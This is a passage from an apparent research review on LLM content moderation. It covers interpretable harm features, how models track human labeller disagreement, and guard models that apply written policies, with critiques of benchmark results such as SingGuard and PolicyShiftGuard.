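Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found features in a smaller Gemma model that divide harm by different criteria. The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what one part of a layer computes. One feature is defined by content and covers requests for confidential information, whether medical, classified or of some other kind. Another is defined by action and phrasing, and responds to short commands to carry out a harmful action. A third covers nearly every category of harm. The model's refusals depended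 more on the two narrow features than on the broad one.

These divisions don't match policy categories. A policy might put medical records under privacy and military secrets under national security, while a single feature responds to requests for both. The feature for short commands has no counterpart in the taxonomies described earlier, because none of them restricts requests based on length. This feature could make the model treat a blunt request differently from a long, polite one for the same thing, even though a policy would apply to both in the same way.

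Features also vary with depth. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists features that were active on harmful requests in Llama 3.1. In layer 3 they concerned individual ideas such as lying and spying. Layer 7 had more concrete scenarios such as making bombs, and layer 11 had fraud and hiding evidence. Layer 15 had broader themes, including illegal activities and abuse or hate, which come closest to the names of policy categories. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such features are in each layer.

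The pattern may differ in other models. Khindkar and Povarova found that in layer 9 of Gemma, the main features for dangerous requests concerned procedures such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. By layer 31, the main features concerned apologies and warnings, which belong more to the reply than to the request.

### How far to trust the descriptions

The case for matching features to policy categories rests heavily on short automatic descriptions, and these can change with the prompts that the describer receives. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the same features on different sets of prompts:

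| Feature | Prompts | GPT-4's description |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | All datasets combined | Commissioned communications that harm the public |
| 550 | CoCoNot | Requests for an unsupported medium |
| 7137 | All datasets combined | Requests with missing input or external content |
| 7137 | Help with crimes | Requests for malware and doxxing |
| 7137 | Tasks beyond the model's abilities | Requests to translate or transcribe attached media |

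Joad and colleagues conclude that the features are sensitive to context. A simpler possibility is that the descriptions mainly reflect the choice of prompts. If every prompt concerns crime, the 20 that activate a feature most will too, even if the feature responds to something else, such as a request to produce a document. A feature's description may therefore match a policy category only because researchers used that category to select the examples.

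Other descriptions seem to have little to do with harm. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) linked features to refusal in two models. Some of these features had descriptions about harm or violence, but most concerned programming or punctuation. Similarly, Khindkar and Povarova classed only three of their 15 strongest features for dangerous requests as directly about harm. Four concerned related subjects, such as biology procedures and security credentials, and four the structure of the conversation.

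If a feature's description seems irrelevant, the description may be wrong, the feature may respond to the form of a request, or the feature may have several uses. To distinguish these, researchers could ignore the description and treat the feature as a classifier, recording when it is active on matched pairs from several categories and comparing the results with labels assigned under a particular rule. Unreliable descriptions are less of a problem for the shared core, because researchers can count features and steer with them without naming them.

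### Different training runs and larger autoencoders

A feature also depends on the autoencoder that produced it. Training starts from random values, and more than one set of features can reconstruct the same hidden states. In the earlier example, $(4, 4)$ was $1(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8)$, but it also equals $4(1, 0) + 4(0, 1)$. If one training run learns $(0.6, 0.8)$ and another does not, a "hate" feature found in the first may have no equivalent in the second.

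A second paper does not help confirm a feature if it relies on the same autoencoder as the first. Joad and colleagues used autoencoders from Google's Gemma Scope release, as did Khindkar and Povarova, and both papers studied the same three layers of the same model. Agreement between them would not show that a feature would reappear if the autoencoder were retrained. A stronger test would be to train several autoencoders on the same hidden states and keep only the features that recur.

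A larger autoencoder may divide a concept into more specific features, which affects how well any one feature matches a policy category. For example, a set of posts might include 100 that break a hate rule, of which 40 are about race, 35 about religion and 25 about caste. A small autoencoder might have one feature for abuse that is active on 90 of these posts and on 60 rude posts that the rule allows. Its recall would be 90% and its precision 60%. A larger autoencoder might have a separate feature for racial abuse that is active on 38 of the 40 posts about race and on two permitted posts. Its precision would be 95%, but its recall for the whole category would be only 38%. The model's hidden states are the same in both cases, but the first feature is too broad for the rule and the second is too narrow.

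Swain and Dutta had 16,384 features per layer for their small Gemma model and ten times as many, 163,840, for a Qwen model. If the Qwen features turned out to divide harm more finely, the reason might be the larger number of features rather than a difference between the models.

Researchers could combine the larger autoencoder's features for race, religion and caste to approximate the hate rule more closely. But they would be using the rule to choose the features, and with tens of thousands to choose from, some combination is likely to fit almost any set of labels. Success on those labels would show only that the information is available, much as a probe does. It would be fairer to fix the combination in advance and test it on new borderline posts, including a slur in a history lesson and the same slur in an insult.

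## How models handle the cases that divide people

A model passes the fourth test of correspondence if its boundary for a category falls where the policy's does. Only borderline cases can show this, so one check is whether the model is uncertain about the posts that divide people. A model that is 99% sure about a post that splits labellers evenly has a sharp boundary where people don't have one. Passing this check is a weaker requirement than matching the policy's boundary, since a model could be uncertain about the right posts and still lean the wrong way on most of them.

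### Thirteen models on fourteen labelling tasks

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, though it uses political science tasks rather than content policies. It covers 14 yes-or-no categories, such as negative campaigning and moral rhetoric, each taken from a different published study, with 100 texts per category. Nakamura, Tan and Yean labelled every text themselves, without discussing it, and had 13 language models label the same texts from the same instructions. Agreement among their own labels, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

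To see how models handle texts that divide people, the researchers left out each person in turn and averaged the results. Suppose Cara is left out. A text counts as clear if Ann and Ben give it the same label and ambiguous if they differ. In both cases, the model's label is checked against Cara's. Cara's label can't be used in the sorting, because then the label the model must match would help decide whether the text was ambiguous.

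On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the models matched the held-out person on 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. On the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

This drop is weak evidence of the models' uncertainty, because any answer, however confident, will match fewer people when people disagree. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, that disagreement among people was by far the best predictor of whether the three models they tested agreed with a given labeller.

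Comparing the models with each other gives better evidence, because the human labels are then used only to sort the texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement between models with Gini impurity:

$$\text{Gini}_i = 2p_i(1 - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the 13 models that answer "yes" to text $i$. The result is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. If 11 answer "yes" and 2 answer "no", it is $2 \times 11/13 \times 2/13$, or about 0.26. If only one model disagrees with the rest, it is about 0.14.

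The models disagreed more on the texts that divided people, but even there their average disagreement was only about that of an 11-to-two split. Average Gini impurity was 0.075 on texts where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. On the tasks with lower human agreement, the corresponding averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

Some of this could be due to weak models failing on difficult texts, since the 13 included Mistral 7B, which did much worse than the rest. But for most of the individual models, small changes to the prompt also changed more labels on texts where people had split. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) reports a similar link across 600 cases. Average human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75–0.78 where models gave different answers and 0.35–0.64 where they gave the same one.

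Part of the shared difficulty came from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one unclear codebook, their agreement with one another (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new rules and labelled the same texts before, which probably helped. The models had neither advantage, but most of the recent ones also agreed with people more often under the new rules. Two of the smallest models got worse.

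### Confidence within a single model

Models can disagree about a post even when each is confident. If eight answer "yes" and five answer "no", each with 99% confidence, the Gini impurity of their answers is 0.47. A platform that runs only one of them would get no warning that the post is contentious.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single model can estimate how people will split. They used posts labelled for hate speech, comments labelled for emotion, and pairs of chatbot replies. For each item, they measured the gap between the model's estimate and the actual share of labellers who chose the positive label. If 40% of labellers call a post hateful and the model estimates 10%, the gap is 0.3.

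Researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base models. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The reasoning models had the smaller gap in only 18% of comparisons on items where at least a third of labellers disagreed with the majority, compared with 62% on randomly chosen items, which included many that people agreed about.

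One explanation is that training that rewards a single right answer gives a model no reason to allow for a second. The evidence is indirect, because four of the five reasoning models learned by imitating the written reasoning of the largest, DeepSeek-R1, and did not go through the reward training themselves. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, because ordinary chat models gave better estimates on the divisive items in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned step by step first.

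On the divisive items, asking a model for a percentage beat sampling ten answers and counting them in 98% of comparisons. The two methods measure different things, since a model can estimate that 40% of people would object to a post and still give the same verdict in all ten samples.

These results are compatible with those of Nakamura and colleagues, who studied differences between models, because Ni and colleagues studied one model's estimate of how people split. The reasoning models Ni and colleagues tested date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

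Studies of offensive language have found overconfidence too. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that models were often too confident about posts with low agreement, and that training on such posts helped. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 online comments. The model's uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with human disagreement (−0.04). It gave a 96% chance of toxicity to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of people had called toxic.

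Specialised classifiers were better at identifying divisive comments. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the commercial model's uncertainty identified the most divisive ones with an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.75 for Google's Perspective classifier. Perspective had an advantage because its training data included comments from the same dataset.

Yadav recovered some of the missing information by asking the commercial model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult. Average uncertainty over the six answers identified divisive comments in the full set with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the single question about toxicity. On a separate hate speech dataset, the method's AUC was 0.52, close to chance.

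Models can also be too cautious. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models labelling court opinions could answer "uncertain". For most models, the most common mismatch with people was answering "uncertain" where a person had picked a side.

### Where a policy needs uncertainty

A moderation decision can be hardest when most labellers agree. Suppose leaving up a toxic comment does five times as much harm as removing a harmless one, and treat the share $p$ of people who call a comment toxic as the chance that it is. The expected harm is then $5p$ from leaving the comment up and $1 - p$ from removing it. These are equal, and the decision is hardest, when $p = 1/6$.

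The difficult decisions under this policy are on comments that about 17% of people would flag. The policy clearly favours removing a comment that splits people evenly, because the penalty is 2.5 for leaving it up and 0.5 for removing it. A model that applied the policy perfectly would therefore be confident about removing many comments that divide people. Yadav uses this calculation to argue for measuring human disagreement separately from the risk of a heavily penalised decision. If a model is confident about an evenly split comment, that is evidence that it doesn't match the labellers, but it may still match the policy.

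### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the share of labellers who gave each answer. If three of five people call a post offensive, its soft label is $(0.6, 0.4)$, whereas the majority label is simply "offensive". The difference affects training. With the usual loss function, a soft label gives the lowest loss when the model's probability $q$ for "offensive" is 0.6:

$$L = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1 - q)$$

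When a model is trained on the majority label, the loss keeps falling as $q$, the probability the model gives that label, approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty on a post that two in five people would label differently.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, compared the two kinds of training on tasks that included a set of offensive posts with five labellers each. Their method teaches a model to give a label, reasons and a confidence score, then rewards confidence that matches the human shares. These are the results for Qwen3 8B on the offensive posts:

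| Training | Accuracy on majority label | Average gap from human share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.27 |
| Majority labels | 82% | 0.20 |
| Human shares | 84% | 0.16 |

Training on majority labels reduced the gap because the model favored the majority label more often, even though the training also pushed many of its probabilities close to 0 or 1.

This makes the gap a poor measure of uncertainty on its own. On average, 83% of labellers agreed with the majority in this dataset, so a classifier that gave every post its majority label with 100% confidence would have an average gap of about 0.17, nearly as good as the best result in the table. A fairer test would use only posts with a narrow majority, or check separately whether the classifier's confidence falls as disagreement among labellers rises.

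Researchers can also build soft labels from models' answers instead of people's. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises recent evidence that these labels only partly match human disagreement and that how closely they match varies by model.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers with a guaranteed error rate. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) sets out the standard steps. Researchers take labelled examples the model was not trained on and score each one as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. They then choose a cut-off from these scores and, for a new item, include every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

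For example, with 99 calibration posts and a permitted error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this cut-off is 0.8. If the model gives a new post a 70% chance of being hateful, "hateful" scores 0.3 and "not hateful" scores 0.7, so the set contains both labels. If it gives another post a 95% chance, "not hateful" scores 0.95, which is above the cut-off, so the set contains only "hateful". Over many new posts from the same source, the sets will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time.

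The guarantee of conformal prediction assumes that each post has one correct label. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the guarantee may fail when people legitimately disagree about the label. It uses a variant called Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which counts a calibration post several times with different people's labels.

The variant restores coverage, but it can't add information that the model's probabilities lack. For example, a model might always give the majority label a probability of 95% in a dataset where 16% of individual labels go against the majority. If the sets are calibrated on majority labels, each contains one answer, even for posts that split people 60 to 40. Calibrating on individual labels raises the cut-off to 0.95, so every set contains both answers, even for posts that nobody disputes. These sets have a valid coverage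 guarantee, but they are useless for finding borderline cases.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) used the scores without building sets. They tested four small models on datasets about hate speech, offensiveness, violence and acceptability, and reported that the models' uncertainty rose with disagreement among labellers. The link was strongest for offensiveness, where each message had about 32 labellers, and weak for violence.

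Models sometimes chose a rating that no labeller had given, and the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones in these cases. This looks like overconfidence, but some of these ratings may be ordinary minority opinions that the dataset missed. Three of the datasets had only about six labellers per item. If 15% of people would choose a rating, there is a 38% chance that none of six labellers will.

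### Predicting individual labellers

Some disagreement depends on who is judging, so a model might predict it better if it had information about the labeller. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual labels in five datasets, including the chatbot conversations in DICES-350. Along with the text, some versions received the labeller's age, gender, race and education, and others received only an ID number.

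Labellers' demographics improved the predictions a little, and their ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no real difference. The small gain from demographics came mainly from labellers with a unique combination of traits, which worked as an ID. Neither kind of information helped for labellers who were not in the training data. The models had apparently learned particular people's habits and very little about how groups differ.

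Models given labellers' ID numbers also reflected disagreement better than models given only the text. This fits the earlier evidence that labellers have stable preferences. However, the approach needs past labels from each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping labellers by how often they agree, which needs only anonymous IDs and avoids a separate model for every person.

Without such training, labellers' demographics are also a poor predictor of whose labels a model will match. Brown and colleagues found small effects that changed direction between datasets. Their models agreed more with white labellers on offensiveness and politeness, but less with them on one of the toxicity datasets.

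Lai and colleagues report a more consistent pattern: all four models were least similar to young men from sub-Saharan Africa. They suggest that shared bias in the models' pretraining text causes this. Their evidence is weak, because the pattern appeared only when they profiled the models on datasets other than the one the labellers had worked on. The results on those datasets were almost identical for every model, so the method may be measuring the labellers' habits more than the models.

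### Probing hidden states for disagreement

A model's hidden state might reflect that a post is contentious even if the final probability is 0.99, so overconfident outputs don't show that the model lacks this information. Very few researchers have tested whether hidden states reflect it, and the closest studies either probe models on a different kind of question or use a different kind of network.

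In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) probed models for human disagreement on general-knowledge questions. They used 421 multiple-choice questions that psychologists had asked older adults, such as which band Paul McCartney belonged to. For each question, they calculated the entropy of people's answers, which is higher when the answers are more evenly spread. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict this entropy from the last token's hidden state.

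For Gemma 2 9B, the best probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with human entropy, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on output probabilities. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on human entropy, while the output measures were fixed formulas. The study also had no text-only baseline, so the probe could have relied on topics that older adults find difficult. People disagree on these questions because some don't know the answer, whereas two labellers who disagree about a slur may both understand the post.

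Moore and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions made their output uncertainty less similar to people's. If the same is true of content judgements, base models may show signs of disagreement among people more clearly than the chat models that platforms use.

In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) ran offensive, hateful and toxic posts through a small sentence-embedding model and trained a network on the resulting vectors to predict how much each post's ratings varied. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.3–0.45 with the actual variation. This is probably closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, because most posts had only four or five ratings, which made the measured variation noisy.

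The network did worst on polarised posts. Zhang and Çöltekin measure polarisation with an index that is 1 when half of the raters choose the low end of the scale and half the high end. For posts with an index close to 1, the network predicted values around 0.4. The cause could be the rarity of such posts, chance, or differences between raters that don't appear in the text.

The only evidence Lu and colleagues offer from inside a language model is a two-dimensional plot of its hidden states on a sarcasm task. After they trained the model on the share of people who chose each label, items with low agreement tended to lie between the two classes. Such plots can distort distances, and this model had been trained to express disagreement, so the plot doesn't show that ordinary models represent it.

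### An experiment that could decide the matter

A convincing test has to separate disagreement from moderate severity. On a scale from 0 to 4, a post that every rater scores 2 has the same average as a post that half the raters score 0 and half score 4. An ordinary harm probe could give both posts a score near the middle of the scale. If most posts with middle averages are divisive, the probe will seem to detect disagreement even though it only detects severity.

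Researchers could therefore pair posts that have the same average rating but different spreads, and match them for topic and length. The offensiveness data that Lai and colleagues used would be a good start, because its 4,554 messages have about 32 ratings each, enough to measure the spread far more reliably than the usual three to five ratings.

The probe would try to pick the more divisive post in each pair, using hidden states from an unmodified model and topics that were not in its training data. Researchers would train three rival predictors on the same pairs: one with word counts, one with sentence embeddings like those of Zhang and Çöltekin, and one with the model's own outputs, including its estimate of how many people would object. If the probe clearly beat all three, the hidden states would contain information about disagreement that the outputs don't reveal. If it only matched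 the predictor based on the model's outputs, the test would provide no evidence of such information. If it failed, the case for a representation of disagreement would be weaker, though not refuted.

Researchers could test whether the model uses the information by steering along the probe's direction and checking whether low probabilities rise towards 50% and high ones fall towards it. A direction that made every post seem more harmful would instead raise all the probabilities.

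The offensiveness ratings are people's own opinions, so testing for a policy's boundary would also require labellers to apply a detailed written rule. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, such a rule removed most of the disagreement. If repeat labelling had first caught careless mistakes, the posts that still divided labellers would better show where the rule is unclear about what it covers.

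## Classifiers that are given the policy as text

The evidence so far mostly concerns categories that a model may have stored in its weights during training. A guard model can instead work from a written policy that it receives with each item. If the policy changes, the operator can edit the text without retraining the model.

A guard that is given the policy as text doesn't need a concept that matches the category. For example, Meta bans slurs in ads in any context but allows exceptions in ordinary posts. A text breaks the ad rule if it contains a slur. It breaks the post rule if it contains a slur and the speaker isn't clearly using it in a permitted way, such as to condemn it. A model that can detect slurs and clearly permitted uses, and combine the two as instructed, can apply both rules even if nothing in its weights corresponds to "hateful conduct". A probe might find the category only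 in the hidden states just before the verdict, and it would find a different category there if the policy changed.

### How SingGuard applies a policy

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from Ant Group that checks text and images. The model takes a list of rules, followed by a user's message, any images and the chatbot's response, if there is one. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and the title of the broken rule, with written reasoning if the operator wants it. If no listed rule covers an item, the correct verdict is "safe", however harmful the item is.

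Suppose the list has two rules, one banning slurs in any context and one banning investment advice without a risk warning. The item is a transcript of the Udaiya Chamar video. In its reasoning, SingGuard marks each rule in turn as a hit, not a hit or not applicable. The slur rule would probably be a hit and the investment rule not applicable, so SingGuard would return "unsafe" and the title of the slur rule. If the operator added an exception for the names of historical figures, the verdict should change to "safe".

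A guard could learn to ignore the rules if each training item always had the same label. Bai and colleagues therefore paired the same items with different policies. They removed, merged and reworded rules, widened or narrowed them, added exemptions, and changed how much evidence of intent a rule required. They then relabelled each item under the edited policy. A guard that had only memorised which items are harmful would get many of these examples wrong.

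In a second stage of training, the model wrote an initial verdict, then its reasoning, then a final verdict. The reward depended 80% on whether the final verdict was correct and 20% on whether the model named the right rule. The researchers worried that the reasoning would just defend the initial verdict, so they excluded that verdict, the first token, from the training update.

Operators can choose how much reasoning they want. The fast mode gives only the verdict and the rule, and takes 0.43 seconds per item. The slow mode reasons through every rule and takes 7.28 seconds. A hybrid mode reasons only if the model's confidence in its initial verdict $y_0$ is below a cut-off:

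$$s(y_0) = \frac{p(y_0)}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" a probability of 0.2, its confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. This is below a cut-off of 0.9, so the model would go on to reason. On a test with changed policies, accuracy was 72.0% in fast mode, 74.2% in slow mode and 73.8% in hybrid mode. Hybrid mode therefore kept most of the accuracy gained by reasoning, and it took 0.67 seconds on average, a small fraction of the time slow mode took.

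### Stored rules and written rules

Some guards use both rules learned in training and rules written in the prompt. Alibaba's guard, the subject of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), has 28 built-in categories that appear in its prompt only as names, because the model learned their definitions in training. An operator can add a category, or widen or narrow an existing one, by describing the change in the prompt. A changed category, such as financial advice, could therefore have an old definition in the weights and a new one in the prompt.

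OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard relies more fully on the written policy. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists it as two open-weight reasoning models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that classify content under a supplied policy. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards of this kind, puts the policy and output format in the developer's part of the prompt and the conversation in the user's part.

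Alibaba compared its guard with the smaller OpenAI model on two of its own tests. When the prompt added new rules for an online shop, Alibaba's guard had an F1 of 91% and OpenAI's model had an F1 of 77%. When the prompt widened or narrowed existing categories, the scores were 75% for Alibaba's guard and 67% for OpenAI's model. OpenAI's model caught 95% of violations in the second test, but only 52% of the items it flagged were violations. If about half of the items broke the changed rules, a classifier that flagged everything would also have an F1 of 67%.

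The scores may have been lower in the second test because it was harder, rather than because stored definitions interfered with the written changes. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model without Alibaba's guard training, had a similar drop when it reasoned before answering, from 95% on the first test to 77% on the second.

### The same image under different policies

A guard can score well on ordinary tests without following the policy in its prompt, if that policy happens to match what the guard learned in training. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *PolicyShiftGuard* by keeping the image fixed and changing the policy. Their benchmark has 2,000 test items built from 265 images, 262 of which are safe under some policies and unsafe under others.

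The policies combine seven risk categories, such as nudity and privacy, with settings such as medical education or strict family protection. A medical policy might allow nudity in an educational image that a family policy would block. Each prompt contains one policy per category, and an image is unsafe if it breaks any of them.

To label the images, Song and colleagues kept facts separate from rules. Three vision-language models, which process both images and text, recorded attributes such as "real weapon" or "medical context", and a majority vote settled any differences. A short program then applied each policy to those attributes:

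$$z_{c,p}(x) = f_{c,p}(A_c(x))$$

Here $A_c(x)$ is the list of attributes of image $x$ that matter for category $c$, and $f_{c,p}$ is the rule for that category under policy $p$, which returns "block" or "pass". When an image's label changes between policies, the cause must be the rule, because the attributes stay the same.

The main measure is the Policy Shift Score (PSS). It pairs prompts that have the same image and risk category but opposite correct verdicts, and counts a pair only if the model gets both verdicts right. Suppose two policies block an image and two allow it, which makes four pairs. A model that is right about both policies that block the image but only one that allows it gets two pairs right, so its score for that image is 50%. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0%, and random guessing scores about 25%.

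These are the averages over familiar kinds of policy and policies that Song and colleagues held out of training:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51% | 20% | 2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52% | 59% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 21% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62% | 49% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 58% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 71% | 51% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78% | 77% | 72% |
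| People | 89% | 90% | – |

The three models at the top of the table scored near zero, which is worse than random guessing, so they must usually have given the same verdict under both policies.

Song and colleagues conclude that recognising risky images and revising a verdict under a new policy are different abilities. They cite GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which had an F1 of 59% but a PSS of only 3%. That F1 doesn't show that the model can recognise risky images, because about half of the test items are unsafe and a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67%. Tests with one fixed policy would be better evidence, but published scores on them conflict. For the larger GuardReasoner-VL model on UnsafeBench, a set of safe and unsafe images, Song and colleagues report an F1 of 39%, while Bai and colleagues report 84%. Different prompts might explain the gap. The PSS results do show that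 many guards rarely change their verdicts when they should, however well they recognise risk.

Larger models did better. PSS was 5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 27% for the 72-billion-parameter version, but even the higher score was only slightly above random guessing. Models newer than those in the table may do better, though the results suggest that increasing size alone was not an efficient solution.

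Training on pairs helped much more. Song and colleagues started from the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and first taught it to follow policies whose order and labels they shuffled. They then trained it on the same image under a blocking policy $q^+$ and a permissive policy $q^-$, with an extra penalty:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [s(q^+) - s(q^-)]\big)$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for "unsafe" and $m$ is the gap the researchers want between the scores under the two policies. If $m$ is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6. Raising both scores by the same amount would leave the penalty unchanged, so the model has to respond to the difference between the policies.

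Average F1 was 73% after the first stage and 77% after the second. Without the pair penalty, F1 fell to 59% on the same second-stage training data, so the improvement did not come from the extra data alone. The trained model still did worse on unfamiliar rules, with an F1 of 67% on the held-out kinds of policy compared with 87% on the kinds it had trained on.

### Training on one policy and testing on five

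Piao and colleagues tested transfer more directly, by training a model under one policy and testing it under all five of theirs. The policies run from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the strictest. The table shows accuracy for L1, where F1 is undefined because no image is unsafe, and F1 for the rest:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 21% | 37% | 71% | 70% |
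| On L1 labels | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| On L4 labels | 63% | 15% | 41% | 74% | 58% |
| On L5 labels | 41% | 19% | 41% | 73% | 84% |

After training on L1, where every label was "safe", the model labelled everything safe. Piao and colleagues present this as a failure to generalise, but the model could fit those labels without using the policy. The L5 results are a fairer test. Training on L5 raised the score on L5 by 14 percentage points and changed the others by only 1 to 7 points. The model apparently learned a lot about the L5 policy without learning much about how to follow policies in general.

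Piao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts instead of having the model imitate labelled answers. Training on L1 did less damage this way than with imitation, but the gains were small. Their best guard averaged 49.4% over the five policies, compared with 48.7% for the ordinary model it started from.

### Uneven results under platform rules

The policies in these tests are artificial, but Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) based *POLY-GUARD* on more than 150 real documents, including platform rules, professional codes and laws. They extracted over 1,000 specific rules and had language models with weak safety training write examples that broke each one. They then had a model change each example as little as possible to make it acceptable. The full set has over 100,000 items.

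The 19 guards tested did much better on some categories than on others. Under Instagram's rules, average F1 was 71.5% for hate speech but only 27.3% for identity misrepresentation. Across social media, precision averaged 70% and recall 48%, so the guards missed about half of the violations.

Guards may score lower on identity misrepresentation than on hate speech because their categories don't cover it. The MLCommons list and recent versions of Llama Guard have a category for hate but none for identity misrepresentation. Several of the guards, such as OpenAI's moderation tools, also have categories that users can't change. A low score for one of these guards does not show that it would misapply Instagram's rule if it were given the text.

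Llama Guard's history supports this explanation. Its average F1 on Instagram's categories rose from 29% for the first version to 61% for the fourth, and its F1 on misinformation rose from 5% to 69%, as Meta added categories. But its F1 on hate speech peaked at 78% with the third version and fell to 73% with the fourth. Giving the same guards the text of Instagram's policy would show how much of the remaining gap comes from missing categories.

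### Three explanations for a wrong verdict

When a guard does have the policy and still gets the verdict wrong, a fixed notion of harm may have overridden the text. The best evidence for this comes from SingGuard's test of changed policies. It has four groups of 500 items, and in every group the correct verdict depends only on newly written rules, because none of the default rules in the prompt covers the item. The groups differ in whether a new rule covers the item and whether SingGuard's default taxonomy would call it unsafe:

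| Default label | Covered by a new rule? | Flagged by Qwen3-VL-8B | Flagged by SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Yes | 52% | 76% |
| Unsafe | No | 26% | 28% |
| Safe | Yes | 38% | 57% |
| Safe | No | 6% | 8% |

A guard that followed only the written policy would flag the same share of default-safe and default-unsafe items. SingGuard flagged about 19 percentage points more of the default-unsafe items, whether or not a new rule covered them. For Qwen, a general-purpose model, the gap was 14 points when a new rule covered the items and 21 points when none did. The rules affected SingGuard's decisions much more than Qwen's, but the default label apparently affected both models equally.

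Some of this gap may have other causes. The groups contain different items and rules, and a rule that almost covers a harmful item may be harder to reject than one that almost covers a harmless item. Bai and colleagues also count unusable answers as errors, so the shares in the rows without a matching rule could be slightly too high.

A guard may also fail to detect an attribute that the rule mentions. Piao and colleagues give the example of an image of a revolver in a museum-like display, judged under a policy that allows historical and educational images of weapons. QwenGuard, an image guard with a fixed taxonomy, classified the image as unsafe. Piao and colleagues attribute the error to QwenGuard not taking the policy into account. But QwenGuard's explanation was that the image did not provide educational content, which suggests that it applied the exception but did not detect the museum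 setting. The explanation might not reflect how the model reached its verdict, so either account could be correct.

Song and colleagues found that many models did better on nudity and violence than on privacy, brands or regulated goods, which depend on finer details. This could be because the models missed relevant attributes, although the rules for those categories may also have more complicated exceptions. The three models used for annotation agreed unanimously on 97.5% of attribute decisions, but each image had about 53 attributes to check and most were probably absent, so the models could easily agree that often by chance, without detecting attributes reliably.

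The policy may also be ambiguous. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, based on the MLCommons rules, that bans instructions about voting procedures unless they recommend checking an official source. The same policy allows "general or educational information". If a chatbot answers that the polls close at 8 p.m., either rule could apply, so neither verdict is clearly a mistake. Even the people in Song and colleagues' test disagreed with the official labels on 10–12% of items, because of some mixture of unclear rules, wrong labels and carelessness.

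Long policies are harder to apply because a guard must first find the relevant clauses. It could detect every attribute correctly and still miss an exception several pages into the policy. *LPG* (2026) proposes training guards to refer to particular clauses at each step of their reasoning, instead of relying on a general judgment that the content is dangerous.

### What hidden states could add

The policy-shift studies above measured only verdicts, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could start by running the guard on the museum revolver and similar images, once under a policy with an exception for education and once under a policy without it. They would then train a probe to detect the educational setting and test it on images the guard misjudged. If the probe did well on correctly judged images but failed in every layer on the misjudged ones, a missing attribute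 would be the likely cause.

If the probe succeeded on the misjudged images, the information was present and the error had another cause. Researchers could test whether that cause was a fixed notion of harm by ablating the general harm direction and comparing the effect with that of ablating random directions. If the harm direction was overriding the policy text, removing it should correct many wrong verdicts under the permissive policy. The guard should also keep blocking the same images under the strict policy, since otherwise the ablation might just have made it more lenient.

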